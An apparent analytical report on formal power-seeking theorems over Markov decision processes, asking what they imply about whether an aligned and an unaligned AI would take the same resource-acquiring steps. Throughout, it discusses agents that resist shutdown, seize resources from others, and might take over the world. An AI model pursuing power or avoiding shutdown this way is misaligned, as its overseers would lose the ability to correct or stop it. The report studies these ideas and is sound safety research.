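# What Power-Seeking Theorems over Most Goals Imply about Two Particular Agents

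## The question and the concepts it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals, meaning goals an agent pursues for their own sake, give the agent reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation or acquiring energy, money and computers. AI risk researchers mostly use the thesis to predict how a system will behave when nobody knows its goals, but it is harder to apply to two particular agents.

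Suppose two AI systems start with the same budget, hardware and knowledge of the world. One, the aligned agent, serves the wishes of the people who deployed it. The other, the unaligned agent, values only a goal unrelated to human wishes, such as calculating digits of pi. Both would benefit from having more computers. Would the two acquire computers in the same way, and if they did at first, when would their behavior start to differ?

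An argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, depends on the answer. Its premise, the strategy-stealing assumption, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a corresponding strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. If the assumption holds, people with aligned AI systems need not stop every unaligned system from competing with them, because they can keep their share of the future by doing much the same things. This works only where a strategy that serves the unaligned goal also serves the human one as well or nearly as well. Formal results on power-seeking are relevant because they show that in certain environments most goals favour keeping options open. But the assumption compares an aligned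 agent with a given rival, and a result about most goals does not show whether it holds for a particular pair.

### The informal thesis

The idea is older than the formal results. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his main example is a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is off, so it resists shutdown. It also tries to acquire more space, time, free energy and matter, because these would let it play more chess, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from someone else. Omohundro held that the same resources help with almost all goals.

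The chess robot has one goal and no scruples, so it is a good model of the unaligned agent but a poor model of the aligned one. People object to theft, so an agent that serves their wishes has a reason to leave other people's computers alone. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this, since such a reason can counteract a drive. His thesis can therefore be true of nearly all goals and still fail, in the respects that matter here, for the agent whose goal is to do what people want.

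The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He says some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He includes resources because mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Even an agent that cared only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, because it could use them to compute better ways to use the planet and to build stronger defences around it.

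Bostrom's definition includes the inference that convergent values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents" because they would help with many goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits this into two claims, Goal Realization (certain things would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents are likely to pursue those things). Thorstad thinks Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals at once and will not always advance one at the expense of the rest. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

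A defender of Bostrom can reply that Thorstad has described the goals incompletely. If the agent's final goal already includes fairness and other people's welfare, robbing the bank does not serve that goal, and an agent that declines is still pursuing it. This reply is correct as far as it goes, and the formal models discussed below take the same approach by representing everything the agent cares about in a single ranking. But it does not help compare two agents. Once the aligned agent's goal includes human scruples, the means that best serve it may differ from those that best serve the calculation of pi, and whether they do has to be checked.

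Bostrom expects a superintelligent agent to pursue the convergent values, but he does not claim that anyone can predict which actions it would take to do so. He notes that a late starter may have nothing left to colonise if rivals have already secured the accessible resources of the cosmos. He also says that strategic considerations between powerful agents may qualify his examples in ways not yet fully understood. Even an agent without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped because one of its final values requires it to abstain. These qualifications matter here because the two agents are competitors and differ in what they will abstain from.

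The closest Bostrom's abstract comes to a claim about pairs of agents is the claim that agents with any of a wide range of goals will pursue "similar intermediary goals". Agents can pursue similar intermediary goals in different ways. For example, an aligned agent and an unaligned agent may both want cheap electricity, and the quickest way to get it may be a dam that floods an inhabited valley. The unaligned agent builds the dam. The aligned agent builds something slower, or first spends a year negotiating with the residents. An observer who recorded only that each agent "sought energy" would miss that their actions differed from the first decision.

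### A map of rooms

Saying exactly when two agents take the same steps requires a model of steps, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the best-known formal results on the subject. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there.

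For example, an agent might start in the hall of a house with six rooms, where each room is a state and each door is an action. One door in the hall opens into a closet and another into a corridor, which has doors to a library, a kitchen and a workshop. The closet, library, kitchen and workshop are end states, because they lock behind the agent and it can never leave. Each door in this house always leads to the same room, but in the general model an action can have random outcomes, such as a door that leads to the library nine times in ten and to the kitchen otherwise.

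A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there. In these models, the reward function is the agent's entire goal, so an aligned and an unaligned agent in this house differ only in the six numbers their reward functions assign to its states. The model leaves out anything people care about, including their objections to theft or to flooded valleys, unless it is reflected in the aligned agent's six numbers.

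A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "in the hall, take the corridor door; in the corridor, take the library door." With two choices in the hall and three in the corridor, the house allows six policies. They produce only four paths, because the three policies that choose the closet never reach the corridor, where they would differ. An optimal policy is one that earns the most reward under a given reward function. Every reward function has at least one, as Turner and colleagues note, and may have several. If an agent's goal gives the kitchen and the workshop the same value, and no other room does better, the model does not determine which of them the agent enters. Comparing two agents by their optimal policies can therefore mean comparing two sets of paths.

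"The most reward possible" needs one more ingredient, since an agent who stays somewhere for ever collects infinitely many rewards. The usual device is a discount rate, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of reward shrinks with each step of delay. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states along a path and R is the reward function, then the value of the path is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

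Suppose the closet is worth 0.6 per step, the library 1, and every other room 0. An agent that goes to the closet arrives after one step and earns 0.6γ/(1−γ) in total, while one that goes to the library arrives after two steps and earns γ²/(1−γ). The closet is better when γ is below 0.6, and the library is better when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, for example, the closet yields 0.6 and the library 0.5, while at γ = 0.9 the closet yields 5.4 and the library 8.1. Two agents with the same reward function can therefore diverge at the first step because one is more patient than the other, so comparing their goals is not enough to predict whether they will take the same path.

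Turner and colleagues point out that when γ is close to 0, the agent goes wherever the next reward is highest. If the rewards of all rooms come independently from the same probability distribution, the corridor is then no more likely than the closet to be optimal, however many doors lie behind it. Any general tendency to keep options open therefore depends on the agent giving weight to later rewards.

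Some results replace discounting with average reward, the reward per step over an unlimited run. In the house, this equals the reward of the end state, which is 0.6 for the closet and 1 for the library. The rooms along the way make no difference, because a finite number of steps contributes nothing to an infinite average. Suppose the corridor had a reward of −100. An agent with γ at 0.9 would get −81.9 from the library path and would choose the closet. An agent that maximises average reward would still walk through the corridor to the library. Average reward suits goals that concern only the distant future. It is less suited to an agent that serves human wishes, because harm done on the way to a good outcome doesn't count unless it affects the end state.

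### Three claims

With the house in hand, it is possible to separate three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence easily run together.

The majority claim is that most goals favour some step that gains power. For example, four reward functions each give 1 to a different end state and 0 to every other room. The corridor door is optimal under all of them except the one that rewards the closet. Entering the corridor also gains power in an informal sense, because it keeps three end states within reach, while the closet offers one. Turner and colleagues prove much more general results of this type, with an exact measure of power, but these results are still about how many reward functions favour an option.

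The shared-start claim, that two named agents take the same early steps, does not follow from the majority claim. If the aligned agent's reward is in the closet and the unaligned agent's is in the library, they separate at the first door, even though the corridor is still the best choice for three goals in four. This assignment is plausible. Suppose the closet stands for shutdown, and the people the aligned agent serves have asked it to shut down. The aligned agent's goal is then in the minority because the agent is aligned.

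Others who have used the result read it the same way. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), which relies on the work of Turner and colleagues to justify helping an agent by widening its choices, concedes that the guarantee holds for most optimal policies but not for any particular one. That is a reasonable basis for helping someone whose goals are unknown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise presents instrumental convergence as a way to make some predictions about an agent whose final goals are completely unknown. The goals of the two agents here are only partly unknown, since knowing that one of them serves human wishes is already a good deal of information. Someone who could write down both reward functions could work out the optimal policies and compare them, without needing a result about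 most goals.

The shared-path claim is that the two agents follow nearly the same path until late. Neither the shared-start claim nor the majority claim implies this. If the aligned agent's reward is in the library and the unaligned agent's is in the workshop, both goals belong to the majority and both agents take the corridor door, but the agents separate at the next step.

The length of the shared prefix, the run of steps from the start that two paths have in common, depends on the layout of the house. If the house had a thousand corridors in a row instead of one, and the doors to the library, the kitchen and the workshop were in the last, the library agent and the workshop agent would share a thousand steps instead of one. Yet three of the four goals would still favour the corridor door. We therefore cannot infer anything from the share of goals, however high, about how long agents with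 two of those goals would stay together.

Two agents can also act alike without taking the step that most goals favour. If both place their highest reward in the closet, and no other room is worth anything to them, they will both take the step that most goals disfavour and follow the same path forever. Agents can act alike because their goals are alike, or because the environment has a single good route to many different goals. Strategy-stealing depends on the second reason, since it concerns agents whose goals differ.

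## Reading what the theorems prove about most goals

Turner and colleagues claim that most goals favour some step that gains power, but they use "most" differently from its everyday sense. In their sense, most goals can favour a step that fewer than half of all goals strictly prefer. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know what Turner and colleagues count, which goals they group together, and how large a majority they require.

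### Options as lists of visits

Turner and colleagues first describe what an agent can do in an environment, leaving its goal aside. They write each course of action as a list with one entry for every state, which they call a visit distribution. The entry for a state is the total discounted time the agent spends there:

f(s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s′ at step t)

In the house described above, walking from the hall through the corridor to the library gives the hall an entry of 1, the corridor γ, the library γ²/(1−γ), and the other rooms 0. The value of a course of action is the sum of each entry times the reward of that state, where the environment determines the lists of entries and the goal determines the rewards.

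The paper's running example is an environment with eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a terminal state that it can never leave. Going left takes it to an entry point, from which it can move to an upper or a lower state. It can stay in the lower-left state indefinitely, but from the upper-left state it has to go back down. The right side has the same layout, except that the agent can also stay in the upper-right state. Once the agent has chosen a side, it cannot cross over or return to the start.

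Four lists begin with a move to the left and six with a move to the right. Every left-hand list has a mirror image on the right. The two extra lists on the right both end with the agent staying in the upper-right state forever, which has no counterpart on the left. Some lists can be ignored because, for every goal, another list does at least as well. Turner and colleagues call these lists dominated. For example, an agent that alternates forever between the two right-hand states would always do at least as well by staying in whichever one it values more.

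### Measuring power

Their measure of power is the average value an agent could get from a state, taken over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s under reward function R, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The factor in front rescales the result to reward per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

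Suppose each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The closet has a POWER of 1/2, because an agent there gets only the closet's reward. The corridor has a POWER of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws. In the left-or-right environment, the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2 and the lower-right state has 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws. The lower-left state has (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and about 0.58 when γ is close to 1. This is less than 2/3 because an agent that prefers the upper-left state can be there only every other step.

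In the paper's terms, one action "seeks more POWER" than another if the first leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER, regardless of the agent's motive.

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the distribution puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only the terminal state, that state has the highest POWER. The measure also assumes that the agent finds the best policy, however hard that is. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that the person has the power to win. They define a variant for agents that know only some of the available policies. Under this variant, an agent may have more power in a state with fewer options if those options are easier to find.

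### What "most" means

Since any state can have the highest POWER under some distribution, Turner and colleagues need a way to compare states and actions without relying on a single distribution. They use permutations, which keep a reward function's list of values but reassign them among the states. The reward functions produced by all possible permutations make up the original function's orbit.

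The four goals that each reward a different end state of the house belong to one orbit. Three of these goals favour the corridor. The orbit's other two goals put the 1 in the hall or the corridor, where the agent cannot stay. Under those two, every end state is worth 0, so an agent that maximises average reward has no reason to prefer either door.

By the paper's definition, an inequality holds for most goals when, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly reverse it. Ties count for neither side, and an even split is enough.

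The left-or-right environment shows how weak this can be. The agent again maximises average reward. A goal that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of eight members, of which two favour right, two favour left and four are tied. A goal that gives 1 to two states has an orbit of 28 members. Eleven strictly favour right, eight strictly favour left, and nine are tied because both are optimal or neither is. Right wins in the paper's sense, although only 39 percent of the orbit strictly favours it.

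Turner and colleagues state the definition for probability distributions over reward functions, with a single reward function as the special case that puts all the probability on one function. The general form is useful when rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. Permuting such a distribution leaves it unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit and the inequality has to hold for it, which means right is at least as likely as left to be optimal.

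These results give each member of an orbit equal weight. The paper notes that people may be more likely to specify some members than others, and whether real goals resemble draws from an orbit is a separate question.

### Three results and their conditions

The main results all use the idea of one set of options containing a copy of another. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller if some permutation that swaps some states in pairs and leaves the rest alone turns every list in the smaller set into a list in the larger.

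Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at the same state. It assumes that the lists that begin with the first action contain a copy of the lists that begin with the second. The proposition then has two halves, each with a further condition:

- If the agent can never return to the present state after taking the second action, then for most goal distributions the first action seeks at least as much POWER.
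- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond the two actions only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) now, then the first action is optimal for most goals.

Both halves hold at every discount rate. The left-or-right environment meets all the conditions, with right as the first action, and the extra lists on the right make the opposite inequality false.

The house does not meet the proposition's conditions. The path to the closet has two non-zero entries, for the hall and the closet, while any path through the corridor to an end state has three, so swapping rooms cannot turn one into the other. If a lobby stood between the hall and the closet, so that the closet was also two steps away, the proposition would apply. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries it needs as hard to satisfy.

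Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by ignoring the states an agent only passes through. It concerns agents that maximise average reward, and it replaces visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time an agent spends in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes that an agent can bring about from its present state. If D contains a copy of D′, and no other undominated outcome shares a state with either set, then for most goals it is optimal to end up in D rather than D′. In the house, D can be the library, the kitchen and the workshop, and D′ the closet. The conditions then hold however long the corridor is.

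Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state. If an agent can be certain of reaching and staying in at least two different states, then for most goals it is optimal to end up somewhere other than any given one of them. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim, that ending up in the given state is optimal for most goals, is false. Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so it must never enter that state if it is to end up elsewhere. In their Pac-Man example, one move leads into a ghost and a "game over" screen, while the other moves keep thousands of final outcomes reachable, so avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions. These reward functions are defined over the states of the game, and few of them resemble its real score.

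The theorem and the corollary are exact only for average reward. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so a strict difference in POWER at the limit also holds for very patient agents. They leave it to future work to show the same for the share of goals that make an action optimal.

### Why the counting works

The proof matches goals in pairs. Suppose an agent in the left-or-right environment has a goal under which left is optimal and right is not. If M is the value of its best left-hand list and m is the value of its best right-hand list, then M is greater than m. Swapping the reward of every state on the left with that of its mirror image on the right gives the other goal in the pair.

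The mirror image of the best left-hand list is now worth M, so the best right-hand list is worth at least M. Every left-hand list is now worth what its mirror image was worth before the swap, which was at most m. The terminal state keeps its reward, which is at most M because left was optimal. Right is therefore optimal under the new goal, and left is not.

Applying the swap twice restores the original goal, so the swap never turns two different goals into the same one. Each goal that strictly favours left therefore has its own partner that strictly favours right, so at least as many goals strictly favour right as strictly favour left. We can show this without working out an optimal policy for any of them.

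The matching does not work in the other direction. An agent that values only the upper-right state can stay there forever. After the swap, it values only the upper-left state, which it can occupy at most half the time. If a goal also gives some value to other states, one of them may be the better choice after the swap.

The proof constructs pairs of goals whose agents diverge at the first step. It shows that one side of this split has at least as many goals as the other, but it does not identify goals that lead to the same path.

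### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Real agents rarely act optimally, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument doesn't require optimality. It covers decision procedures that take a parameter, such as a utility function, and return the probability of choosing an option from set A or from set B. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation that turns every parameter under which the agent is more likely to choose A into one under which it is more likely to choose B. The matching proof relied on this property, so the same majority result follows.

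Their simplest example is a Pac-Man game with three possible outcomes: death, an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table shows the choices of an agent that maximises utility, an agent that minimises it, and a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Utility of the two fruits, then of death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
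|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | fruit | death | fruit |
| 10, 0, 5 | fruit | fruit | even chance |
| 5, 10, 0 | fruit | death | fruit |
| 5, 0, 10 | death | fruit | even chance |
| 0, 10, 5 | fruit | fruit | even chance |
| 0, 5, 10 | death | fruit | even chance |

The maximiser and the minimiser each survive under four of the six assignments, even though the minimiser is trying to do as badly as possible. For the satisficer, two assignments favour fruit, none favours death and four are tied. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for several other procedures, including one that draws a few options at random and takes the best. An agent that always chose death would be an exception, because changing its parameter would not change its choice.

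The minimiser's result shows that the tendency comes from the number of outcomes of each kind, not from survival being useful to the agent. There are two fruits and one death, so any procedure that responds only to the outcomes' utilities will choose fruit under more of the assignments.

Turner and Tadepalli also measure the size of the majority. Suppose n different permutations each retarget the agent from A to B, and no two of them ever produce the same parameter. Each parameter that favours A then has n partners that favour B. If a members of an orbit strictly favour A and b strictly favour B, it follows that b is at least n times a, and so

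b/(a+b) ≥ n/(n+1)

Tied members also rank B at least as high as A, so adding them to both the numerator and the denominator cannot lower the fraction. At least n/(n+1) of every orbit therefore ranks B at least as high as A. In the house, the closet can swap places with each of three end states, so n = 3 and the share is at least three quarters. If one direction offers 500 copies of what the other offers, the share is at least 500/501, or about 99.8 percent. Some of the goals in that share may be indifferent between A and B.

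The result can reverse depending on what the permutation rearranges. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. An agent that picks its first action by the reward attached to the action itself will avoid the ladder under most reward functions, because there are four other actions. But if each of those four actions leads to death, an agent that cares about final outcomes will climb down under most reward functions, because nearly all outcomes require it to survive.

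How retargetable a learning algorithm is also depends on how capable it is. If the only reward in Montezuma's Revenge is for being in the initial state, any reasonable learning algorithm trains an agent that stays there. If the reward moves to the end of the game, most algorithms train an agent that fails to reach it, so changing the goal does not retarget them. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable, though they describe this as speculation. They also list an AI aligned with human interests among the cases where their results are not concerning or not applicable. One of the two agents in the strategy-stealing comparison is such an AI.

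### Inferences that go too far

Turner and colleagues write that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions. They mean that, for any single reward function, at least as many functions in its orbit favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller. This doesn't predict what an agent with that particular function will do, because the function may be one of those that favor the smaller set, as the goal that rewards only the closet does.

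A second mistake is to use Theorem 6.13 to predict an agent's route. The theorem covers where agents end up, and Turner and colleagues warn that it does not show which actions take them there. For most goals, a robot that could idle in the middle of a room will not stay on that spot for ever, but it may still cross it every day. Proposition 6.9 concerns only the next action. Turner and colleagues suggest that it gives most agents a reason not to break a vase immediately, since an intact vase leaves more options, including breaking it later.

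Sometimes the step that gains less power is the better one for most goals. Turner corrected his own earlier reading on this point in a blog post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. In his example, a person can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because it keeps all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two people in three do better to go straight to college. The 2021 paper includes a similar case, in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the alternative leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. This is possible because POWER is an average, so a large gain under a minority of goals can raise it even when there is no gain under the majority.

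Two claims can also each hold for most goals without both holding for most goals. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues observe that the terminal state has less POWER than the lower-left state under most distributions, and the lower-left state less than the lower-right, but these need not be the same distributions. The same is true of steps. Imagine three goals and three steps: raising money, buying computers and securing electricity. The first two steps serve the first goal, the last two serve the second, and the first and last serve the third. Each step serves two of the three goals, but no goal is served by all three steps.

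Strategy-stealing is largely about resources, and the 2021 paper contains no theorem about resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others in the environment, but they say that this is an extrapolation. They do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. The paper's related work mentions turnpike theory, which studies paths of accumulation in economics, but the proofs do not use it. Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, separates what he proves from what he predicts. He writes that he proves "reasonably broad conditions" under which instrumental convergence holds, and that he predicts most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world.

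### Random and reversible environments

All the results in the 2021 paper assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and optimal behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal behaviour, but they do not see how to apply their theorem to environments that are both infinite and only partly observable. Critics online have also objected that the theorems generally fail when outcomes are random, and that they fail wherever the agent can take a reversible step.

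The critics are right about randomness in many realistic cases, because a copy has to match exactly. Suppose each door in the corridor leads to the intended room eight times in ten and to each of the other two rooms one time in ten, while the closet door still always leads to the closet. The closet is then the only place where an agent can be certain of ending up. Swapping rooms cannot make a certain outcome uncertain, so Theorem 6.13 does not apply.

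Its conclusion can also fail. Take a goal that gives −100 to one room and 0 to the others. If the bad room is the closet, the agent should take the corridor. If it is the library, the kitchen or the workshop, even the best corridor door has a one-in-ten chance of leading there, which makes the average reward −10, so the agent should take the closet for a certain 0. The closet is therefore the better choice for three of the four goals in this orbit. With +100 in place of −100, the corridor is better for three of the four, as it was when the doors were reliable. A little randomness is enough to reverse the majority among goals that have one outcome to avoid.

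Randomness does not always have this effect. If the closet door also led to one of three rooms, with the same chances of 80%, 10% and 10%, the copy would be exact again and the theorem would apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the condition hard to meet, and they leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work. In their Pac-Man example, if the ghosts moved at random and the final screen recorded their positions, no agent could be certain of reaching any particular final screen while still alive, so Corollary 6.14 would not apply. Most goals might still favour staying alive, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but the paper would not have proved it.

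Critics overstate the objection about reversible steps, because the condition about returning in Proposition 6.9 restricts only the action with fewer options. For example, an agent might choose between entering a terminal state and walking into a garden, where it can stay or come back. The proposition applies in full even though the walk is reversible. Entering the terminal state and staying there has the same structure as entering the garden and staying there, and the agent cannot return from the terminal state, which is the option the condition restricts.

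If the agent can undo both actions, that condition fails and the half of the proposition about POWER no longer applies. Little could be proved about POWER here, because another result in the paper shows that when two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1−γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so a patient agent gains or loses almost no POWER by taking a step it can immediately reverse. The half about optimal actions can still hold, but only if the options beyond the two actions have the required symmetry. Theorem 6.13 cannot distinguish between the actions, because the same long-run outcomes remain available after both.

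This limits what the theorems imply about the early stages of a competition for influence. An agent that rents computers can end the lease, and one that buys them can often sell them. To the extent that such steps are reversible, the theorems give little support to the claim that most goals favour them.

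## Turning a share of goals into a claim about two agents

Turner and colleagues compare their count of goals to a vote in which every member of an orbit has one ballot. If the vote splits 75 percent to 25, we can't tell whether two particular voters agreed, but we can limit how often two voters disagree. If we also know how the two were picked, we can calculate the probability that they agreed. The same arithmetic works for goals once we define what it means for two agents to behave alike.

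At the end of his paper, Tarsney notes that if the utility of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, one can calculate how likely a random agent is to make any choice or sequence of choices. He considers only one agent and leaves the calculations to future research. The calculations below are for two agents. They are original to this report, though they need little beyond the definitions already given.

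### Three measures of overlap

The simplest measure is the length of the shared prefix. In the house, an agent going to the library and an agent going to the workshop share a prefix of one step.

An observer can calculate this number from the agents' behaviour, but it ignores everything after the first difference. Suppose one agent buys computers and then signs an electricity contract, while another does the same in the opposite order. Their shared prefix has length zero, yet after two steps they are in the same position. The number also doesn't measure how much a difference matters, and where outcomes are partly random, two agents that follow the same policy can diverge by chance.

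A comparison of visit distributions avoids some of these problems. Turner and colleagues prove that the entries of any visit distribution add up to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ therefore turns them into shares of the agent's discounted time, and we can define the distance between two agents as half the total difference between their shares:

distance = (1−γ)/2 · Σₛ |f₁(s) − f₂(s)|

The distance is 0 if both agents divide their time among the states in the same way, and 1 if they visit no state in common. A visit distribution averages over chance events, so two agents with the same policy always have a distance of 0.

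In a layout without loops, two paths that share their first k steps and no state after that have a distance of γᵏ⁺¹. For the library agent and the workshop agent, this is γ², or 0.81 when γ is 0.9. With a thousand corridors in a row and γ at 0.99, the distance is about 0.00004, because almost all the weight falls on the states the paths share. If γ is 0.9999, the distance for the same two paths is about 0.90. As γ approaches 1, the distance approaches 1 for any shared prefix of fixed length, and only the end states matter for agents that maximise average reward.

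This measure treats all differences between states alike, so two libraries with the same books are as far apart as a library and a furnace. It also gives little weight to states an agent visits only briefly, so an agent that floods a valley on its first day and then behaves exactly like another agent will be very close to that agent.

To find out what a difference costs, we need one of the agents' goals. The imitation loss is the value an agent loses by following another agent's path for k steps before pursuing its own goal. If the other agent's path runs through the states u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, starting where the imitator starts, then

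loss(k) = V\*(u₀) − [R(u₀) + γR(u₁) + … + γᵏ⁻¹R(uₖ₋₁) + γᵏV\*(uₖ)]

where R and V\* belong to the imitator. For an agent that maximises average reward in a building where every path ends in an end state, the formula becomes simpler: the loss is the reward of the best end state within reach at the start, minus the reward of the best one still within reach after k steps. It never falls as k grows, since each copied step can remove choices but cannot add any.

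Suppose an aligned agent that maximises average reward values the closet at 1, the library at 0.95 and the other rooms at 0, while an unaligned agent values the library at 1 and everything else at 0. They separate at the first door, so their shared prefix is zero and the distance between their end states is 1. But the aligned agent could follow the unaligned one to the library and lose only 0.05, whereas the unaligned agent would lose all its reward if it followed the aligned one into the closet. The loss depends on which agent copies the other, and for strategy-stealing the aligned agent's loss is the relevant one.

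If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that copies another forever loses at most the distance between them, measured in reward per step. The loss can be much smaller than the distance. For example, the two identical libraries have a distance of 1 and a loss of 0.

Imitation loss also has weaknesses. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves an agent's choices unchanged but makes its loss ten times as large, so losses can be compared only on a common scale. The examples below use rewards from 0 to 1. Imitation loss also measures value, whereas strategy-stealing is about influence. Finally, it assumes that the imitator can copy each of the other agent's steps, as if each agent were alone in the building.

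### From one agent to two

If a share p of the goals in a pool would lead an agent to take a certain step, and two agents' goals are drawn independently from that pool, both agents take the step with probability p². In the house, an agent whose best room is equally likely to be any of the four end states takes the corridor door with probability 3/4. Two such agents both take it with probability 9/16, or about 56 percent.

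Where the majority is weak in the paper's sense, agreement can be rare. In the left-or-right environment, the orbit of goals that reward two states has 28 members, of which 11 strictly favour right and 8 strictly favour left. Although more of these goals favour right than left, two goals drawn independently are more likely to strictly favour opposite directions (about 22 percent of the time) than to both strictly favour right (about 15 percent).

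Independence is a strong assumption. The two agents may have learned from the same data, which would make their goals more alike than independent draws, or someone may have built one to oppose the other. If each goal taken alone still comes from the same pool but nothing is known about how the two are connected, the only guarantee is that both agents take the step with probability at least

2p − 1

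or zero, if that is negative. The first agent refuses the step in a share 1−p of cases, and so does the second. In the worst case they never refuse together, so their refusals spoil 2(1−p) of all pairs. For the house, this leaves a guarantee of one half. At p = 1/2 there is no guarantee at all, and one half is the share at which the paper's definition of "most" is already satisfied.

The Pac-Man example of Turner and Tadepalli can illustrate the worst case. Four of its six goals make a fruit the best outcome, and two make death the best. If the two agents' goals are drawn independently, both lead to fruit with probability 4/9. Suppose instead that the goals are paired so that each agent's two death-favouring goals are matched with fruit-favouring goals of the other. Each agent's goal is still equally likely to be any of the six, but only two of the six pairs lead both agents to fruit, so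 the probability falls to 1/3, which equals 2 × 2/3 − 1.

The matching proof itself produces pairs of this kind, because it maps every goal that strictly favours the smaller side to a partner that strictly favours the larger one. If a pool contains only these goals and their partners, and each goal is paired with its own partner, then p = 1/2 and no pair agrees on the first step.

Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish instrumental convergence in a form strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. He and the defenders of the thesis disagree about how agents in general will behave, so someone could side with the defenders and still not know how a particular pair will behave. If nine goals in ten favour a step, an arbitrary agent will probably take it, but the probability that two such agents both take it is only guaranteed to be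 at least eight in ten.

The two agents' goals may also come from different pools. Suppose a share p of the goals an unaligned agent might have favours the step, and a share q of the goals an aligned agent might have also favours it. If the agents are independent, both take the step with probability pq. Without assuming independence, the guaranteed minimum is p + q − 1. If p is 0.9 but q is 0.1 because the step involves evading a shutdown request, independent agents both take it 9 percent of the time, and the guaranteed minimum is zero. A theorem that weights every member of an orbit equally cannot provide p or q for goals that people or training processes have selected.

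### Several steps in a row

Strategy-stealing involves more than one step. Suppose there are k steps, each favoured by a share p of all goals. Each step loses at most a share 1−p of the goals, and in the worst case every step loses different ones. The guaranteed share of goals that take all k steps is therefore

1 − k(1−p)

or zero if that is negative. With p at 0.99, the guarantee is 90 percent after 10 steps, 50 percent after 50 and nothing after 100. For the earlier example of money, computers and electricity, where p is 2/3, the guarantee after three steps is zero, which is also the actual share.

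The share of goals that would lead an agent to take all fifty steps may be much higher than the guaranteed minimum. It is 99 percent if the same one percent of goals leads to refusal at every step, and about 61 percent if refusals at different steps are independent. The theorems do not distinguish between these cases because they compare options one pair at a time.

Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-1 result raises p to at least n/(n+1). Ignoring ties, the guarantee over k steps becomes 1 − k/(n+1), which reaches zero after n+1 steps. With 500 copies at every step, at least 80 percent of goals take all of the first hundred steps. For two agents whose goals may be connected in any way, we have to subtract the possible refusals of both, so the guarantee that both take all hundred steps falls to about 60 percent.

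These figures show only that both agents take the steps on the list. The agents may take them in different orders or by different means, and they may move apart afterwards.

### Many rooms behind one door

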